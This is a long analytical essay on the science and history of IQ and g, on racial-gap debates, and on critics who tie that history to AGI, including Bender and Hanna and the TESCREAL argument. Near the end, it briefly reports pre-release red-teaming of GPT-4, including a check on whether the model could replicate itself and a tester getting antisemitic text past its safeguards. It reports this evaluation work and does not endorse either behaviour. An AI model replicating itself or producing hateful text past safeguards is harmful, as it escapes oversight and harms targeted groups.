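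Shalizi does not believe that minds work in Thomson's way either. He offers the model as a counterexample and admits that the *g* it produces is too neat, because it passes single-factor checks that real intelligence tests fail. A LessWrong post, also called *g, a statistical myth*, defends him against a critic who took the simulation too literally. The post adds that Shalizi would be more convincing if he had a believable theory of thought that fitted the data and contained nothing resembling *g*.

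### Mutualism and process overlap

At least two groups of psychologists have tried to supply such a theory. Van der Maas and colleagues think that mental abilities affect one another as they develop. A child with a better short-term memory can learn better strategies, for instance, and those strategies then make the memory more efficient. The psychologists use lakes as an analogy. If lakes with better water also had more plants and more kinds of fish, a factor analyst would find a general factor of lake quality, but a biologist would look for ways in which the water, plants and fish affect one another.

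They call this *mutualism*, and they borrow its mathematics from the study of animal populations:

growth of xᵢ = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢxᵢ(ΣMᵢⱼxⱼ)/Kᵢ

Here xᵢ is a child's current level in ability i, aᵢ is how fast it grows, Kᵢ is the limit it would reach without help from other abilities, and Mᵢⱼ is how much ability j helps it. The sum runs over all the other abilities. The first term slows growth as the ability approaches its own limit, and the second adds the help from the others. Growth stops when xᵢ = Kᵢ + ΣMᵢⱼxⱼ, so each ability ends up at its own limit plus what the others contribute.

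In a model with two abilities, suppose each helps the other with a strength of 0.2. A child whose limit is 10 for each ability ends up at 12.5 in both. If the first limit were 12, the child would reach 14.6 in the first ability and 12.9 in the second, even though the second limit is unchanged. Across a population in which the two limits are independent and vary equally, the final levels of the two abilities would correlate at about 0.38. With more abilities helping one another, a general factor appears in the test scores, even though the model contains no general ability.

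Mutualism and Spearman's model can be as hard to tell apart as Thomson's and Spearman's. Van der Maas and colleagues showed in 2017 that if every ability helps every other equally, mutualism implies the same correlations as a one-factor model with equal loadings. Evidence about how abilities develop is more useful. Gilles Gignac objects that mutualism should make the correlations build up over childhood, whereas *g* is already stable from the age of three. Van der Maas and Kan reply that his main premise is mistaken. In 2017 Rogier Kievit and colleagues tested people aged 14 to 25 twice, and found that those with better vocabularies gained more in reasoning and those with better reasoning gained more in vocabulary. Mutualism predicts this, but a study of two abilities over a short period cannot show that mutualism explains all of *g*.

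*Process Overlap Theory* (Kovacs and Conway, 2016) instead revises Thomson's idea that tests draw on abilities at random. In this theory, Burgoyne et al. (2022) explain, every test uses the same pool of general processes, while tests with similar content also share specialised ones. The general processes are mainly those that control attention and working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it. A verbal test and a spatial test therefore correlate because both need attention, and two verbal tests correlate more strongly because both also need language.

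Kovacs and Conway argue that the pool of processes common to every test is not just *g* under another name, because it contains several processes and no single quantity underlies them all. Kovacs and Conway (2019) therefore treat IQ as an index of specific abilities rather than the reflection of a general one. Van der Maas and colleagues draw the same distinction by comparing thermometers with economic indices. Temperature causes the readings on a set of thermometers, whereas an economic index summarises how companies are doing and does not cause any of them to prosper. If IQ is like the index, it is still a proper measurement, but a high *g* does not explain why someone solved a problem.

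*Getting Spearman off the skyhook*, a paper by researchers in Edinburgh, suggests as a compromise that the correlations might reflect many things biologically but probably reflect a single trait psychologically. It also questions whether the processes that psychologists infer from tests correspond to processes in the brain. Defenders of *g* face the same difficulty in linking test results to the brain. Over the past century they have proposed processing speed, working memory, brain size and neural efficiency as the source of *g*. There is evidence that all of these matter, but none has been generally accepted as the single cause. Van der Maas and colleagues allow that Spearman's, Thomson's and their own explanations could all be partly right.

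### What IQ predicts

Test scores can be useful even if nobody knows what underlies them. The American Psychological Association's task force put the correlation of IQ with school grades at about 0.5, and with total years of education at about 0.55. A correlation of 0.5 means differences in IQ account for a quarter of the variance in grades. Causation runs in both directions, because schooling also raises IQ. A 2018 review by Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob estimated the gain at one to five IQ points for each extra year of education.

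Estimates of how well intelligence predicts job performance have fallen more recently. In 1998 Frank Schmidt and John Hunter put the correlation between general mental ability and job performance at 0.51, which made mental tests look like one of the best ways to choose employees. In 2022 Paul Sackett and colleagues reduced the estimate to 0.31 because they disagreed with a statistical correction. If an employer hires only high scorers, their scores vary less than those of all the applicants, which makes the correlation with performance look smaller than it is, so researchers adjust it upwards. But many of the original studies tested people who already had the job and whom the employer had not chosen by their test scores. Their scores varied almost as much as applicants' scores, so Sackett and colleagues argued that the usual adjustment was far too large. Some personnel psychologists think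 that Sackett and colleagues now adjust too little.

We would expect someone with an IQ of 115 to do the job better than about 69 per cent of people on the older figure, and about 62 per cent on the newer one. Structured interviews, in which every candidate answers the same questions, now predict performance better than mental tests, with a correlation of 0.42. The tests' correlation of 0.31 is still useful to a company that hires thousands of people, but it is a weak guide to how any one of them will perform. According to Gignac and Szodorai, prediction is imperfect partly because intelligence tests measure what people can do at their best, and people do not always apply that capacity in daily life.

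IQ also predicts income, health and longevity, according to *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*. These correlations are a serious problem for the claim that the tests measure nothing, but they do not show that *g* is a single cause. Shalizi imagines a score that adds IQ, physical fitness and good looks. He guesses that it would predict success in life even better than IQ does, but nobody would conclude that the three have a common source.

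### Do the tests measure the same thing in every group?

The 1994 statement and the task force both answered the charge of bias by pointing to equal prediction across groups. Equal prediction is different from *measurement invariance*, the condition that a test relates to the underlying ability in the same way in every group, so that people with equal ability have the same expected score. In the factor model, the loading and the average score at a given *g* must both be the same in each group. A bathroom scale that adds two kilos to every woman's weight is not invariant between men and women, even if its readings are consistent.

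Equal prediction can even be a sign that something is wrong, an argument Shalizi takes from the psychologist Roger Millsap. Suppose, for example, that two groups differ in ability, with averages of 100 and 85, and that a fair test measures ability with a reliability of 0.9. If one person from each group scores 100, our best estimate of their true ability is 100 for the person from the first group and 85 + 0.9 × 15 = 98.5 for the person from the second, because some of the second person's distance from their group's average is probably luck. A fair test would therefore slightly overestimate how well the second person will do later. If it doesn't, either the groups differ less in ability than their scores suggest, or something else is distorting the prediction.

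Shalizi counts this as an outright error in the task force's report. The evidence is less damaging to the tests than he implies, since many American studies find that the tests slightly overestimate how well Black students and employees will perform. But discrimination at college or work could also produce this overestimate, so these studies can't settle the matter.

It is better to test for invariance directly. In 2000 Conor Dolan reanalysed the scores of Black and white American children and found that the data were compatible with invariance, but were not enough to determine whether *g* was responsible for the gap in average scores. Even where invariance holds, it means only that the test treats equally able people alike. If one group has had worse schools, its members may have learned fewer of the skills that the test measures, and a fair test will measure that difference accurately.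 So the absence of bias in a test does not imply that a difference is innate. Shalizi also mentions research in which the gap between Black and white participants disappeared once the experimenters controlled what everyone knew. If that result replicates widely, it would suggest that the usual tests partly measure access to knowledge.

Invariance fails most clearly in comparisons between generations. In 1984 James Flynn reported that average American scores had risen by almost 14 points between 1932 and 1978, or about three points a decade. Few people had noticed, because publishers reset the average to 100 with each new edition of a test. By the standards of 1978, the average American of 1932 had an IQ of about 86, and hardly anyone believes that people were that much less intelligent. In 2004 Jelte Wicherts and colleagues found in five sets of data that the tests did not measure the same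 abilities in the same way in successive generations. Some of the gain must therefore reflect something other than intelligence, such as familiarity with abstract puzzles.

Genes cannot have changed enough in half a century to explain such a rise. In Norway, Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg found in 2018 that scores rose and later fell even among brothers, so changes in which families had children cannot be the main explanation there. These findings make it hard to treat an IQ as a fixed quantity of intelligence that can be compared across any two populations. They also show that the environment can shift a whole population's average by about as much as the gap between Black and white Americans reported in 1994.

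### Heritability and differences between groups

Twin and family studies suggest that genes matter a good deal to differences in IQ among individuals, although researchers disagree about how much. Shalizi prefers a heritability estimate of 0.34, which is below the range in the 1994 statement and leaves out some kinds of genetic influence. Any such estimate describes one population in one range of environments. If every child had the same schooling, heritability would tend to rise, because schools would account for less of the variation. High heritability does not show that *g* is a real cause. Shalizi notes that height and blood fat levels are both heritable, so a meaningless sum of the two would be heritable as well.

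Heritability within groups also doesn't show what causes a difference between them. In 1970 the geneticist Richard Lewontin gave the example of two handfuls of seed from the same bag, one planted in uniformly rich soil and the other in uniformly poor soil. Plants within each plot share the same soil, so their differences in height come entirely from genes, and heritability is 100 per cent. But the difference in average height between the two plots comes entirely from the soil. Similarly, human height is about 80 per cent heritable in rich countries, yet South Korean women born in 1996 are on average some 20 centimetres taller than those born a century earlier.

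Jensen and other *hereditarians*, who think that genes explain part of the gap between racial groups, had a serious reply. Suppose that the heritability of IQ is 0.8 within each group. IQ has a standard deviation of 15 points, so its variance is 225. The environment accounts for 20% of that, or 45, which gives a standard deviation due to environment of about 6.7 points. If genes contributed nothing to a 15-point gap, the average environment of one group would have to be more than two of these standard deviations worse than that of the other. Hereditarians thought this implausible.

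But the calculation assumes that groups differ only in influences that also vary among individuals within a group. Racial discrimination does not fit that assumption, because it can affect nearly everyone in one group and nobody in the other. Americans' average IQ rose by 14 points between 1932 and 1978, far too quickly for genes to explain, yet the same calculation would suggest that the environment was very unlikely to have caused the rise.

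More direct evidence does not favour the hereditarians. In 1961 the psychologist Klaus Eyferth compared children born to German women after the Second World War, some fathered by Black American soldiers and others by white American soldiers. The two groups had almost identical average IQs. The Army had screened its recruits, so the fathers were not a random sample, and the study is suggestive but not conclusive. Hereditarians point to a study of adopted children in Minnesota, in which Black children with white adoptive parents scored lower at 17 than white adoptees. However, the Black children had joined their families later, which could have affected their scores. William Dickens and Flynn calculated in 2006 that the gap between Black and white Americans had shrunk by four to seven points since 1972, although Jensen and Rushton disputed this.

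Modern genetics hasn't supported the claim. In 2018 James Lee and colleagues combined the effects of many genetic variants into a score that predicts how long people stay in education. It accounted for about 11 per cent of the variance among Americans of European ancestry, but for less than 2 per cent among African Americans. Because the score works so differently in the two groups, it can't be used to determine which has the better genes for schooling. The groups are also poor units for genetic comparison. Lewis and colleagues, who defended Morton's measurements, stress that human variation is mostly continuous and that most of it lies within populations rather than between them.

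For these reasons, most researchers now reject the claim that genes explain the gap in average scores. No study has proved that the genetic contribution is exactly zero, and it is hard to see how one could. But those who claim a substantial contribution have to provide the evidence, and they have not done so in more than a century of trying.

### Summary, cause and ranking

Whether *g* or IQ is real depends on what "real" means. *g* is among the best-supported findings in psychology as a summary of how test scores vary together, and Gould's charge of reification does not apply to people who use it only in that way. The claim that *g* causes those correlations is one of several hypotheses that fit them. Psychologists who say that *g* makes people good at many things go beyond the evidence, as do critics who say that Thomson or Shalizi has disproved it. Shalizi himself compares factor analysis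 to a stopped clock, which gives no evidence of the time but could still be right.

Even if a psychologist proved that *g* is a single property of the brain, it would not follow that any racial group had more of it, or that genes were the reason. Brigham's ranking of races by innate intelligence needed both of those further claims. The scientific part of the critique is therefore strongest against rankings like his, and its weakest claim is that the tests measure nothing.

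## How do critics apply this history to artificial intelligence?

Critics who apply this history to AI have to show a connection, because AI researchers do not rank races or test immigrants. Bender and her co-author Alex Hanna, who directs research at the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), look at where AI researchers got their definition of intelligence. Timnit Gebru, the computer scientist who founded DAIR, and the philosopher Émile P. Torres look at who first wanted to build AGI and who paid for it.

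### The definition in the GPT-4 paper

In March 2023 a Microsoft Research team led by Sébastien Bubeck posted *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a paper on GPT-4, OpenAI's newly released language model. The team reported that GPT-4 could solve new and difficult problems in mathematics, coding, medicine, law and other fields. The paper had not been peer reviewed, but within weeks the organisers of an open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments cited it as evidence that AI was becoming competitive with people at general tasks.

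Bender read out the opening of the team's introduction on *A GPT-4 Fanfiction Novella*, a 2023 episode of Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, the podcast she hosts with Hanna. The opening cites a broad definition of intelligence that 52 psychologists had endorsed in a 1994 editorial, Gottfredson's *Mainstream Science on Intelligence*.

While skimming the end of the paper, Bender noticed the team saying that they might need a more robust definition, and she followed their footnote to the editorial. It opens with a complaint that commentators on *The Bell Curve* have misrepresented the science, so she hoped at first that the psychologists would correct a racist book. Then she reached the claims that the tests are not biased and the comparisons of racial groups' average scores.

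Bender and Hanna write that they told Bubeck what the editorial contained, and that he and his co-authors quickly removed the citation and the definition. They give him credit for this but complain that the definition left in the paper refers to no work in psychology or cognitive neuroscience.

The episode is good evidence that AI researchers have borrowed from the IQ tradition without looking at it closely. They had also turned to Gottfredson sixteen years earlier to explain general intelligence. Vrye Weekblad (2024) reports that a contributor to *Artificial General Intelligence*, the 2007 book that gave the field its name, quoted an article in which she argued that *g* underlies all cognitive abilities.

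The footnote is much weaker evidence about what AI researchers believe. On the podcast, Bender said that if you "scratch an AI practitioner, you find a racist", which nobody could infer from a footnote. Hanna gave a milder explanation in the same conversation, saying that computer scientists want something that looks scientific and take whatever is convenient from a neighbouring field, without necessarily accepting the ideas behind it. Her explanation fits the deletion of Gottfredson's definition after a complaint better than Bender's does. People who shared Gottfredson's views on race would have had less reason to delete it, although they might have done so to avoid bad publicity.

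Removing the definition didn't change GPT-4's test results, and the sentence the team had borrowed doesn't mention race. But the removal did matter to the claim in the title, because readers need a definition to judge whether solving the test problems amounts to general intelligence. Bender and Hanna think the definition that remains has no proper source.

The team answered one of Bender's objections but not her objection that the paper lacked construct validity. She argued that a bar exam is supposed to test whether people have the knowledge they need to practise law, but nobody had shown that it measures anything comparable in a language model. This objection has nothing to do with Gottfredson and would apply to any definition the team chose.

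### "Race science all the way down"

Bender and Hanna use this episode to argue, much more broadly, that discussions of intelligence, whether about people or machines, are "race science all the way down". They hold that nobody can measure general intelligence, and that the promise of measuring it has helped people justify racial, gender and class inequality for more than a century. In their view, anyone who talks of "humanlike intelligence" or "superintelligence" relies on the same idea of a quantity by which we can rank people, and now machines.

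Some of their evidence does not support this. They describe two claims from the editorial as claims about racial hierarchy, but neither is about race. The first is that genes matter more than environment to differences in IQ among individuals, and the second is that IQs change little after childhood. The editorial's suggestion that genes could be involved in the gaps between groups would have been better evidence. They also write that *The Bell Curve* attributes racial differences mostly to genes, but Herrnstein and Murray argued that genes may explain part of them.

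Bender and Hanna add that Bubeck's team "had no other source to cite" for a definition, but *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) had already listed more than 70. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter also proposed their own, which defines intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments.

Their definition is an important test of the argument, because Legg also suggested the term "artificial general intelligence" for the 2007 book. The definition doesn't mention people and, unlike an IQ, doesn't place anyone relative to a human population. But it treats intelligence as something an agent can have more or less of, so Bender and Hanna's complaint about ranking still applies. If they object to every such ranking, their objection covers far more than race science, including a biologist's view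 that crows are more intelligent than pigeons.

Bender's own history of AI does not fit the slogan well. In her encyclopedia article, she says that John McCarthy and his colleagues used the term "artificial intelligence" as marketing when they sought funding for a summer project in the 1950s. They needed a name that covered a varied set of problems, appealed to their funder and set them apart from the related field of cybernetics. They conjectured that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. The conjecture may have been naive, but it did not require a view about which people were more intelligent.

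A narrower version of the argument is more persuasive. Bender credits a paper by Alexis Baria and Keith Cross with the point that IQ lets people rank others by intelligence and then place computers in the same ranking. Executives who promise machines many times smarter than humans do talk this way, so the criticism of them is fair. It doesn't apply to someone who only says that a program can do many kinds of work.

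Bender's 2026 article focuses more on definitions. She notes that people use "AI" for programs that predict the shapes of proteins, play chess, match photographs of faces and generate text, although these are separate systems built for different purposes. She argues that any definition that doesn't name a specific technology tends to fall back on human intelligence or on a vague similarity to people. She traces the concept of human intelligence to race science and, citing Gould, objects that it relies on the idea that a single number can represent someone's cognitive abilities. She says similarity to people is unclear because we don't know whether a machine has to do one thing that only people could do before, or everything that people can do. She therefore declines to define AI.

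Her practical advice is sensible, because a claim that is true of a chess program may be false of a chatbot, and writers can avoid confusion by saying which one they mean. But her explanation of why the definitions fail is too simple. OpenAI's definition of AGI compares machines with people at economically valuable work, which is vague, but it doesn't assume that one number can represent a person's abilities. Legg and Hutter's definition has a different weakness, since someone still has to decide which goals and environments count.

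### From eugenics to AGI

Gebru and Torres make a historical argument that doesn't depend on how anyone defines intelligence. In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, published in the journal *First Monday* in 2024, they ask why so many organisations are trying to build AGI when nobody agrees on what it is. They answer that the ideals behind the goal come from the Anglo-American eugenics movement, by way of seven overlapping movements whose initials form the word TESCREAL:

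| Movement | Central idea |
|---|---|
| Transhumanism | People should use technology to enhance their bodies and minds radically |
| Extropianism | Intelligence, lifespan and growth should expand without limit |
| Singularitarianism | AI will improve itself until it far surpasses people |
| Cosmism | Our posthuman descendants should spread through space and re-engineer the universe |
| Rationalism | People can train themselves to reason and decide better |
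| Effective altruism | People should use evidence and calculation to do the most good they can |
| Longtermism | Effects on the far future are among the most important things in ethics |

The critics' history starts with Galton's eugenics, which would have needed many generations to change a population. Some eugenicists were more ambitious. Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race* recounts that in 1957 the biologist Julian Huxley used the word "transhumanism" for his belief that humanity could "transcend itself", and that he became president of the British Eugenics Society two years later. When genetic engineering later made it conceivable to change people within a single generation, a second wave of enthusiasts presented enhancement as a personal choice. Jaiswal (2025), summarizing Gebru and Torres's paper, writes that they doubt this second wave ever abandoned the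 old prejudices.

Gebru and Torres then link transhumanism to the other movements through people who belonged to several of them. Torres's main example is the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a transhumanist who took part in the extropian movement in the 1990s and helped found longtermism. His institute at Oxford shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism. In a public discussion with Gebru, Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Torres said they invented the acronym because listing such affiliations for every person made the paper unmanageable.

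Finally, critics connect these movements to the AI companies. Ben Goertzel, who co-edited the 2007 book on AGI, later wrote *A Cosmist Manifesto* and wanted to build "transhuman AGI". DeepMind's founders raised money from Peter Thiel after attending the Singularity Summit, a singularitarian conference. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of effective altruist causes, gave OpenAI $30 million. Anthropic raised $704 million within about a year of its founding, including $500 million from companies run by the effective altruist Sam Bankman-Fried.

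Much of this is public record. Huxley was a eugenicist, and people who believed in transhumanism or feared superintelligence helped fund the leading AI companies. It is harder to show that this makes AGI a eugenic project, because eugenicists tried to control who had children, and building a computer program does not require that.

Torres says that transhumanism is uncontroversially a form of "liberal eugenics", in which individuals rather than the state choose enhancements. Many transhumanists would reject the label, because the worst crimes of the eugenics movement involved coercion. Torres answers that a liberal programme would probably end up restricting freedom too. This may be true of genetic enhancement, but it has little bearing on software. The remaining similarity is that eugenicists wanted to produce superior people and some AGI enthusiasts want to produce superior minds, though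 a company could want a superior mind simply to sell its work.

Gebru told the Truthdig audience that she had expected to find an indirect connection to eugenics and was surprised to find a direct one. She was referring to Goertzel's wish to create posthumans that were not even human. But she said Goertzel had not been very influential in her part of the field. In her view, people who thought AI might save or destroy humanity were on the fringe a decade earlier and later became central because of money. Her claim is about the investors and executives who set the goals, and she and Torres accept that many people who work on AGI do not hold these beliefs.

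The claim would be easier to assess with an account of what would have happened without the seven movements. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and Microsoft reportedly invested $10 billion in OpenAI in 2023. Both companies had ordinary commercial reasons. The movements probably helped start the race to build AGI, but that doesn't mean they are still needed to keep it going.

### Have the old attitudes survived?

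The shared ancestry matters more if the prejudices persist, and Gebru and Torres say they do. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page introducing their paper, lists racism, xenophobia, classism, ableism (prejudice against disabled people) and sexism as still widespread in the movement to build AGI.

Torres has collected most of the evidence. Truthdig's *Nick Bostrom, Longtermism, and the Eternal Return of Eugenics* discusses a 1990s message to the extropians' mailing list in which Bostrom claimed that Black people were less intelligent than white people. Bostrom apologised for the message and repudiated it in 2023. Torres also reports that several leading longtermists have cited Charles Murray's work with approval. Carla Cremer, a former effective altruist, described an internal scoring system that deducted points from a candidate with an IQ of 100 and awarded points only for an IQ above 120.

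These examples show that some influential people in the movements have held racist views and that others place great value on IQ, but they don't show how common such attitudes are. Torres describes their first Truthdig article as a catalogue of some of the more egregious cases, and one could compile a similar catalogue for almost any large movement. Showing that the attitudes are widespread, or more common than among other academics and executives, would require surveying a fair sample of each group.

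Cremer's example supports the critique best because it concerns a method of assessing people rather than one person's private opinion. But it does not involve race, and a preference for high IQs is not by itself eugenics, because an employer who selects staff by IQ may be foolish or unfair without wanting to influence who has children.

### A system with no defined job

Gebru and Torres also argue that AGI can't be made safe. Engineers usually test a product against a description of its purpose and the conditions in which people will use it. AGI is supposed to do any task in any circumstances, so no such description exists, and testers cannot design adequate tests. Gebru and Torres therefore urge researchers to build systems for defined tasks, for which they can develop safety protocols.

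One of the critics' examples is Galactica, a language model that Meta advertised in 2022 for tasks such as summarising academic papers and solving mathematics problems. Meta took down the public demonstration after three days because users had got it to produce authoritative-sounding nonsense, including antisemitic text. The critics would rather see work like that of Lesan, a start-up that makes translation software for Ethiopian languages. Its chief technology officer reported that investors had walked away because they thought OpenAI and Meta had made his company obsolete, although the large models performed poorly in those languages.

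This argument does not depend on the history, so an engineer who had never heard of Galton could accept all of it. Someone could also accept the whole lineage and still believe that general systems are testable. The argument also applies to the general-purpose chatbots already in use, whether or not anyone calls them AGI.

The objection that AGI is undefined covers two complaints. One is that nobody agrees on what would count as AGI, and researchers can fix that by choosing a definition. *A Definition of AGI*, for example, sets out a measurable standard based on human cognitive abilities. The other is that nobody can list everything a general system will be used for. A definition doesn't solve that problem, because testers can know how able a system is without knowing what people will do with it. Critics of the IQ tradition can also object to the proposal on new grounds, since one of the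 institutions behind it is an institute for applied psychometrics.

Developers can still test a general system for particular dangers. Before releasing GPT-4, OpenAI examined risks involving disinformation, privacy, cybersecurity and weapons, and asked an outside group, the Alignment Research Center, to assess whether the model could replicate itself. On Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, Hanna read OpenAI's report and found that it relied on selected examples, and that OpenAI had designed its safeguards mainly in English and from an American point of view. In one example, the tester asked for an antisemitic message that Twitter would not remove. The released version still wrote one, but in more formal language than the earlier version.

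The tests therefore did find faults in a general system, though this did not ensure that OpenAI corrected them. Gebru and Torres are right that no list of dangers will be complete. That is a reason to use such systems cautiously, but it does not prove that they can never be safe enough for any purpose. A company could restrict a general model to a few uses and test it for those.

A system with a defined task can still be unsafe. Bender gives the example of software that supposedly predicts from a photograph of someone's face whether that person is a criminal. The task is clear, and researchers can measure how often the predictions match the labels in their data, but nobody should be doing this task. Gebru and Torres's advice needs two further conditions, that the task is worth doing and that the data can support it.

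### Replies to the lineage

The best-known reply from the left came from James Hughes, who runs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, and Eli Sennesh, a researcher at Vanderbilt University. In *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL* (2023), they compare the idea that Silicon Valley elites promote a toxic bundle of ideologies to a conspiracy theory, and say that such thinking always misleads. They share some of the criticisms of the ideologies and the elites, but they want the left to correct the philosophies' faults and develop its own hopeful account of technology, which it can't do if it treats every such hope as reactionary. They were still disputing the term TESCREAL on Bungacast's *Are We Living in Fast Times?* (2025).

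"Conspiracy theory" is too strong a label for Gebru and Torres's argument, which describes mostly public affiliations and donations and does not require anyone to have plotted in secret. Bostrom belonged to several of the movements. Some of their members are openly interested in genetic enhancement, and Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* discusses selecting embryos for intelligence. Hughes and Sennesh are more convincing when they object to treating the movements as a single reactionary force, since their own politics are a counterexample; Hughes, for instance, is a left-wing transhumanist.

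Ozy Brennan's *The "TESCREAL" Bungle* makes a similar objection in more detail, but agrees that the label can help outsiders notice assumptions that people in Silicon Valley share. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research because he expects AI to kill everyone, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks delaying it will cause deaths. Yet both assume that human minds are not unique and that AI will largely determine the future. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who would seem to a medieval peasant to have a lot in common.

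Brennan objects that Torres treats everyone who holds one of the beliefs as if they held them all. An effective altruist may worry about AI without wanting to enhance human beings or settle other planets. This matters because the lineage runs through transhumanism. If someone came to effective altruism through an interest in malaria and then became worried about AI, we could infer little about their motives from a link between Huxley and transhumanism.

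Torres has a partial answer to this. At the Truthdig event, they said that people who want to speed AI up and people who fear it disagree mainly about how likely AGI is to kill everyone. In Torres's view, both groups hope for a future in which digital minds colonise space. This is a good reply to anyone who cites the quarrel between Yudkowsky and Andreessen, and Brennan concedes much of it, but it does not apply to effective altruists who never shared that hope.

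Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues raise the same problem in *Unsocial Intelligence*, although they agree with Gebru and Torres that ideas of AGI contain political and ethical values. They warn that critics of AGI, including Gebru and Torres, risk making their target look more uniform than it is. They think disagreements about AGI come from differences in values, which are hard to reconcile with a single ideology behind the whole project.

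*Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, replies to Gebru and Torres by applying their historical method to their own views. It traces their complaints about techno-utopianism to theological and political arguments of the early and mid-twentieth century. According to the post, these arguments have influenced much of the left without its noticing. Even if this genealogy is accurate, it doesn't show that Gebru and Torres are wrong about AGI. Defenders of AGI can likewise reply that a link to Huxley doesn't show that they are wrong.

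## Does a racist history make a concept unusable?

Even if an idea's racist origins cannot show that it is wrong, they might still count against it in some other way. Critics rarely explain why we should not use an idea because racists developed it. There are at least four possible arguments for that conclusion.

| Version | Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | People developed the concept of intelligence to justify a racial and class hierarchy. A concept made for a bad purpose is invalid. | The concept is invalid. |
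| Debunking | People hold a belief about intelligence because it suits them. They would hold it whether or not it was true. | They are not justified in believing it. |
| Contamination | Calling people intelligent also ranks their worth. Nobody can remove this judgement from the word, and the judgement is false. | Nobody can use the word simply to state a fact. |
| Continuity | People who use the concept today still hold the old attitudes. Using it helps them. | Everyone else should avoid the concept, or distrust claims that rely on it. |

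We can test each version on Brigham's claim that one race is innately less intelligent than another, and on a claim someone choosing software might make, that one system solves more kinds of problems than another. The second claim is what many people mean when they call one AI system more intelligent than another, though a critic could say that she never objected to it because it doesn't contain the word "intelligence".

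### The genetic fallacy

Nazi Germany was the first country to ban smoking in public, and its scientists were among the first to link smoking to cancer. *Why the Genetic Fallacy is Not a Fallacy* (Blog of the APA, 2021) recounts that when other countries later considered bans, the tobacco industry asked whether they wanted to follow the Nazis. The question was a distraction, because the case for a ban depends on what smoke does to people.

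Philosophers call it the *genetic fallacy* to assume that where a belief came from determines whether it is true. In *Genealogy, Epistemology and Worldmaking*, the philosopher Amia Srinivasan credits Ernest Nagel and Morris Cohen with naming the fallacy in 1934. At about the same time, Hans Reichenbach distinguished how a scientist discovers a theory from how she justifies it. He had lost his post in Berlin, and he seems to have wanted an answer to the Nazis, who condemned theories of "Jewish origin", including his own.

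*"The AI Con" Con* applies the same rule to Bender and Hanna. It calls the origins of IQ "obviously irrelevant" to whether it is a good idea, and adds that Planned Parenthood's founding by a eugenicist tells us little about whether it is a good institution. This is a sound reply to the origin version of the argument, whichever of the two claims we test. Brigham's ranking fails because of evidence, such as the nearly identical average IQs of the children Eyferth studied in Germany, not because racists wanted it to be true. But "obviously irrelevant" goes too far, since origins can matter without making a concept invalid.

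### When origins do matter

In *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, the philosopher Guy Kahane (2011) explains when a belief's origins count against it. A debunking argument needs a causal premise, that some process explains why a person holds the belief, and an epistemic premise, that the process does not track the truth. Kahane gives the example of someone who decides what to believe by flipping a coin. Her belief may turn out to be true, but she has no justification for it. Vanity and self-interest do not track the truth either.

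The causal premise is hard to establish, because the debunker has to show that the suspect process left no room for evidence to make a difference. Einstein might never have taken up physics if he had been a better musician, but this doesn't discredit relativity, because he also had evidence for it.

Brigham's 1923 argument comes close to meeting this condition. He explained away the higher scores of long-settled immigrants and ruled out comparing children with the same schooling, so it is hard to think of a result he would have accepted as evidence against his ranking. But he retracted it seven years later, so he was not permanently closed to evidence.

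Kahane stresses that even a successful debunking shows only that a belief is unjustified, not that it is false, and that a person may later find good reasons for a belief first formed for bad ones. Jensen offered his calculation about environments as such a reason, and opponents had to show what was wrong with it. Debunking can also apply to both sides. The participants who found fault with scientific abstracts because the conclusions offended them were not following the evidence either. Someone who rejects a genetic explanation of the racial gap *only* because it is offensive is right to doubt it, but for a bad reason.

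According to Kahane, the origins of a belief matter most when people can give no further reasons for it and have to rely on intuition. One such belief in the history of intelligence is that more intelligent people are worth more or have a right to rule, which no test score could support. Many of those who held it, from Plato to Galton, could count themselves among the intelligent, so we have good reason to distrust their intuition. The debunking version of the argument is therefore more effective against the old ideal of rule by the clever than against any particular finding about IQ.

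It has some force against the claim about software, but for commercial reasons. A company would like customers to believe that its system solves more kinds of problem than another, whether or not it does. Instead of taking the company's word for it, customers should give both systems the same problems and count the solutions. If the test is fair, the result won't depend on anyone's motives.

Srinivasan doubts that debunking works as a general method. If beliefs are unjustified whenever a different upbringing would have produced different ones, the debunker's own theory of justification may be unjustified too, because she probably learned it at a particular university at a particular time. This is a serious objection to dismissing all belief in IQ as a product of culture. It is a much weaker objection to the case against Brigham, which relies on specific mistakes in how he treated his evidence.

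### Contamination

Philosophers call a concept *thick* if it both describes and evaluates. To call an act cruel, for example, is to describe it and condemn it. On some accounts "intelligent" is thick too, since it describes what people can do and praises them for it. A critic who takes this view need not show that any belief about intelligence is false. *History and the Critique of Social Concepts* concedes that many arguments from history commit the genetic fallacy, but attributes this to the assumption that a claim deserves criticism only if it is false. A critic can also object to the concepts used to make the claim.

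In *Debunking Concepts* (2023), the philosopher Matthieu Queloz describes several ways to do this. One is to show that a concept presupposes something false. On some theories, a racial slur presupposes that its targets are contemptible because of their race. The group exists, but the presupposition is false, so nobody should use the slur. On the contamination version, "intelligent" also has a false presupposition, that less intelligent people are inferior.

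This is probably too strong. Parents can think one of their children less intelligent than another without thinking that the child matters less. A jury told that a murderer was highly intelligent will not think better of him. People often do use the word to rank one another's worth, but they can use it correctly without making that judgement, which they could hardly do with a slur.

The contamination version also creates a problem for critics of Brigham, most of whom want to say that he was wrong. Some philosophers hold, controversially, that a sentence with a false presupposition is neither true nor false. If they are right and "intelligent" has such a presupposition, Brigham's claim was not false. To say that he was wrong, his critics need a concept of intelligence that allows claims like his to be false.

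Queloz offers them a better option, which he calls ethical debunking. His example is a young woman who comes to suspect that the concept of chastity mainly serves men who want to restrain women. She stops thinking about her life in those terms, without deciding that statements about who is chaste are false. Similarly, a teacher could accept that IQ predicts grades and still refuse to think of her pupils as more or less intelligent, because she has seen how the label affects them.

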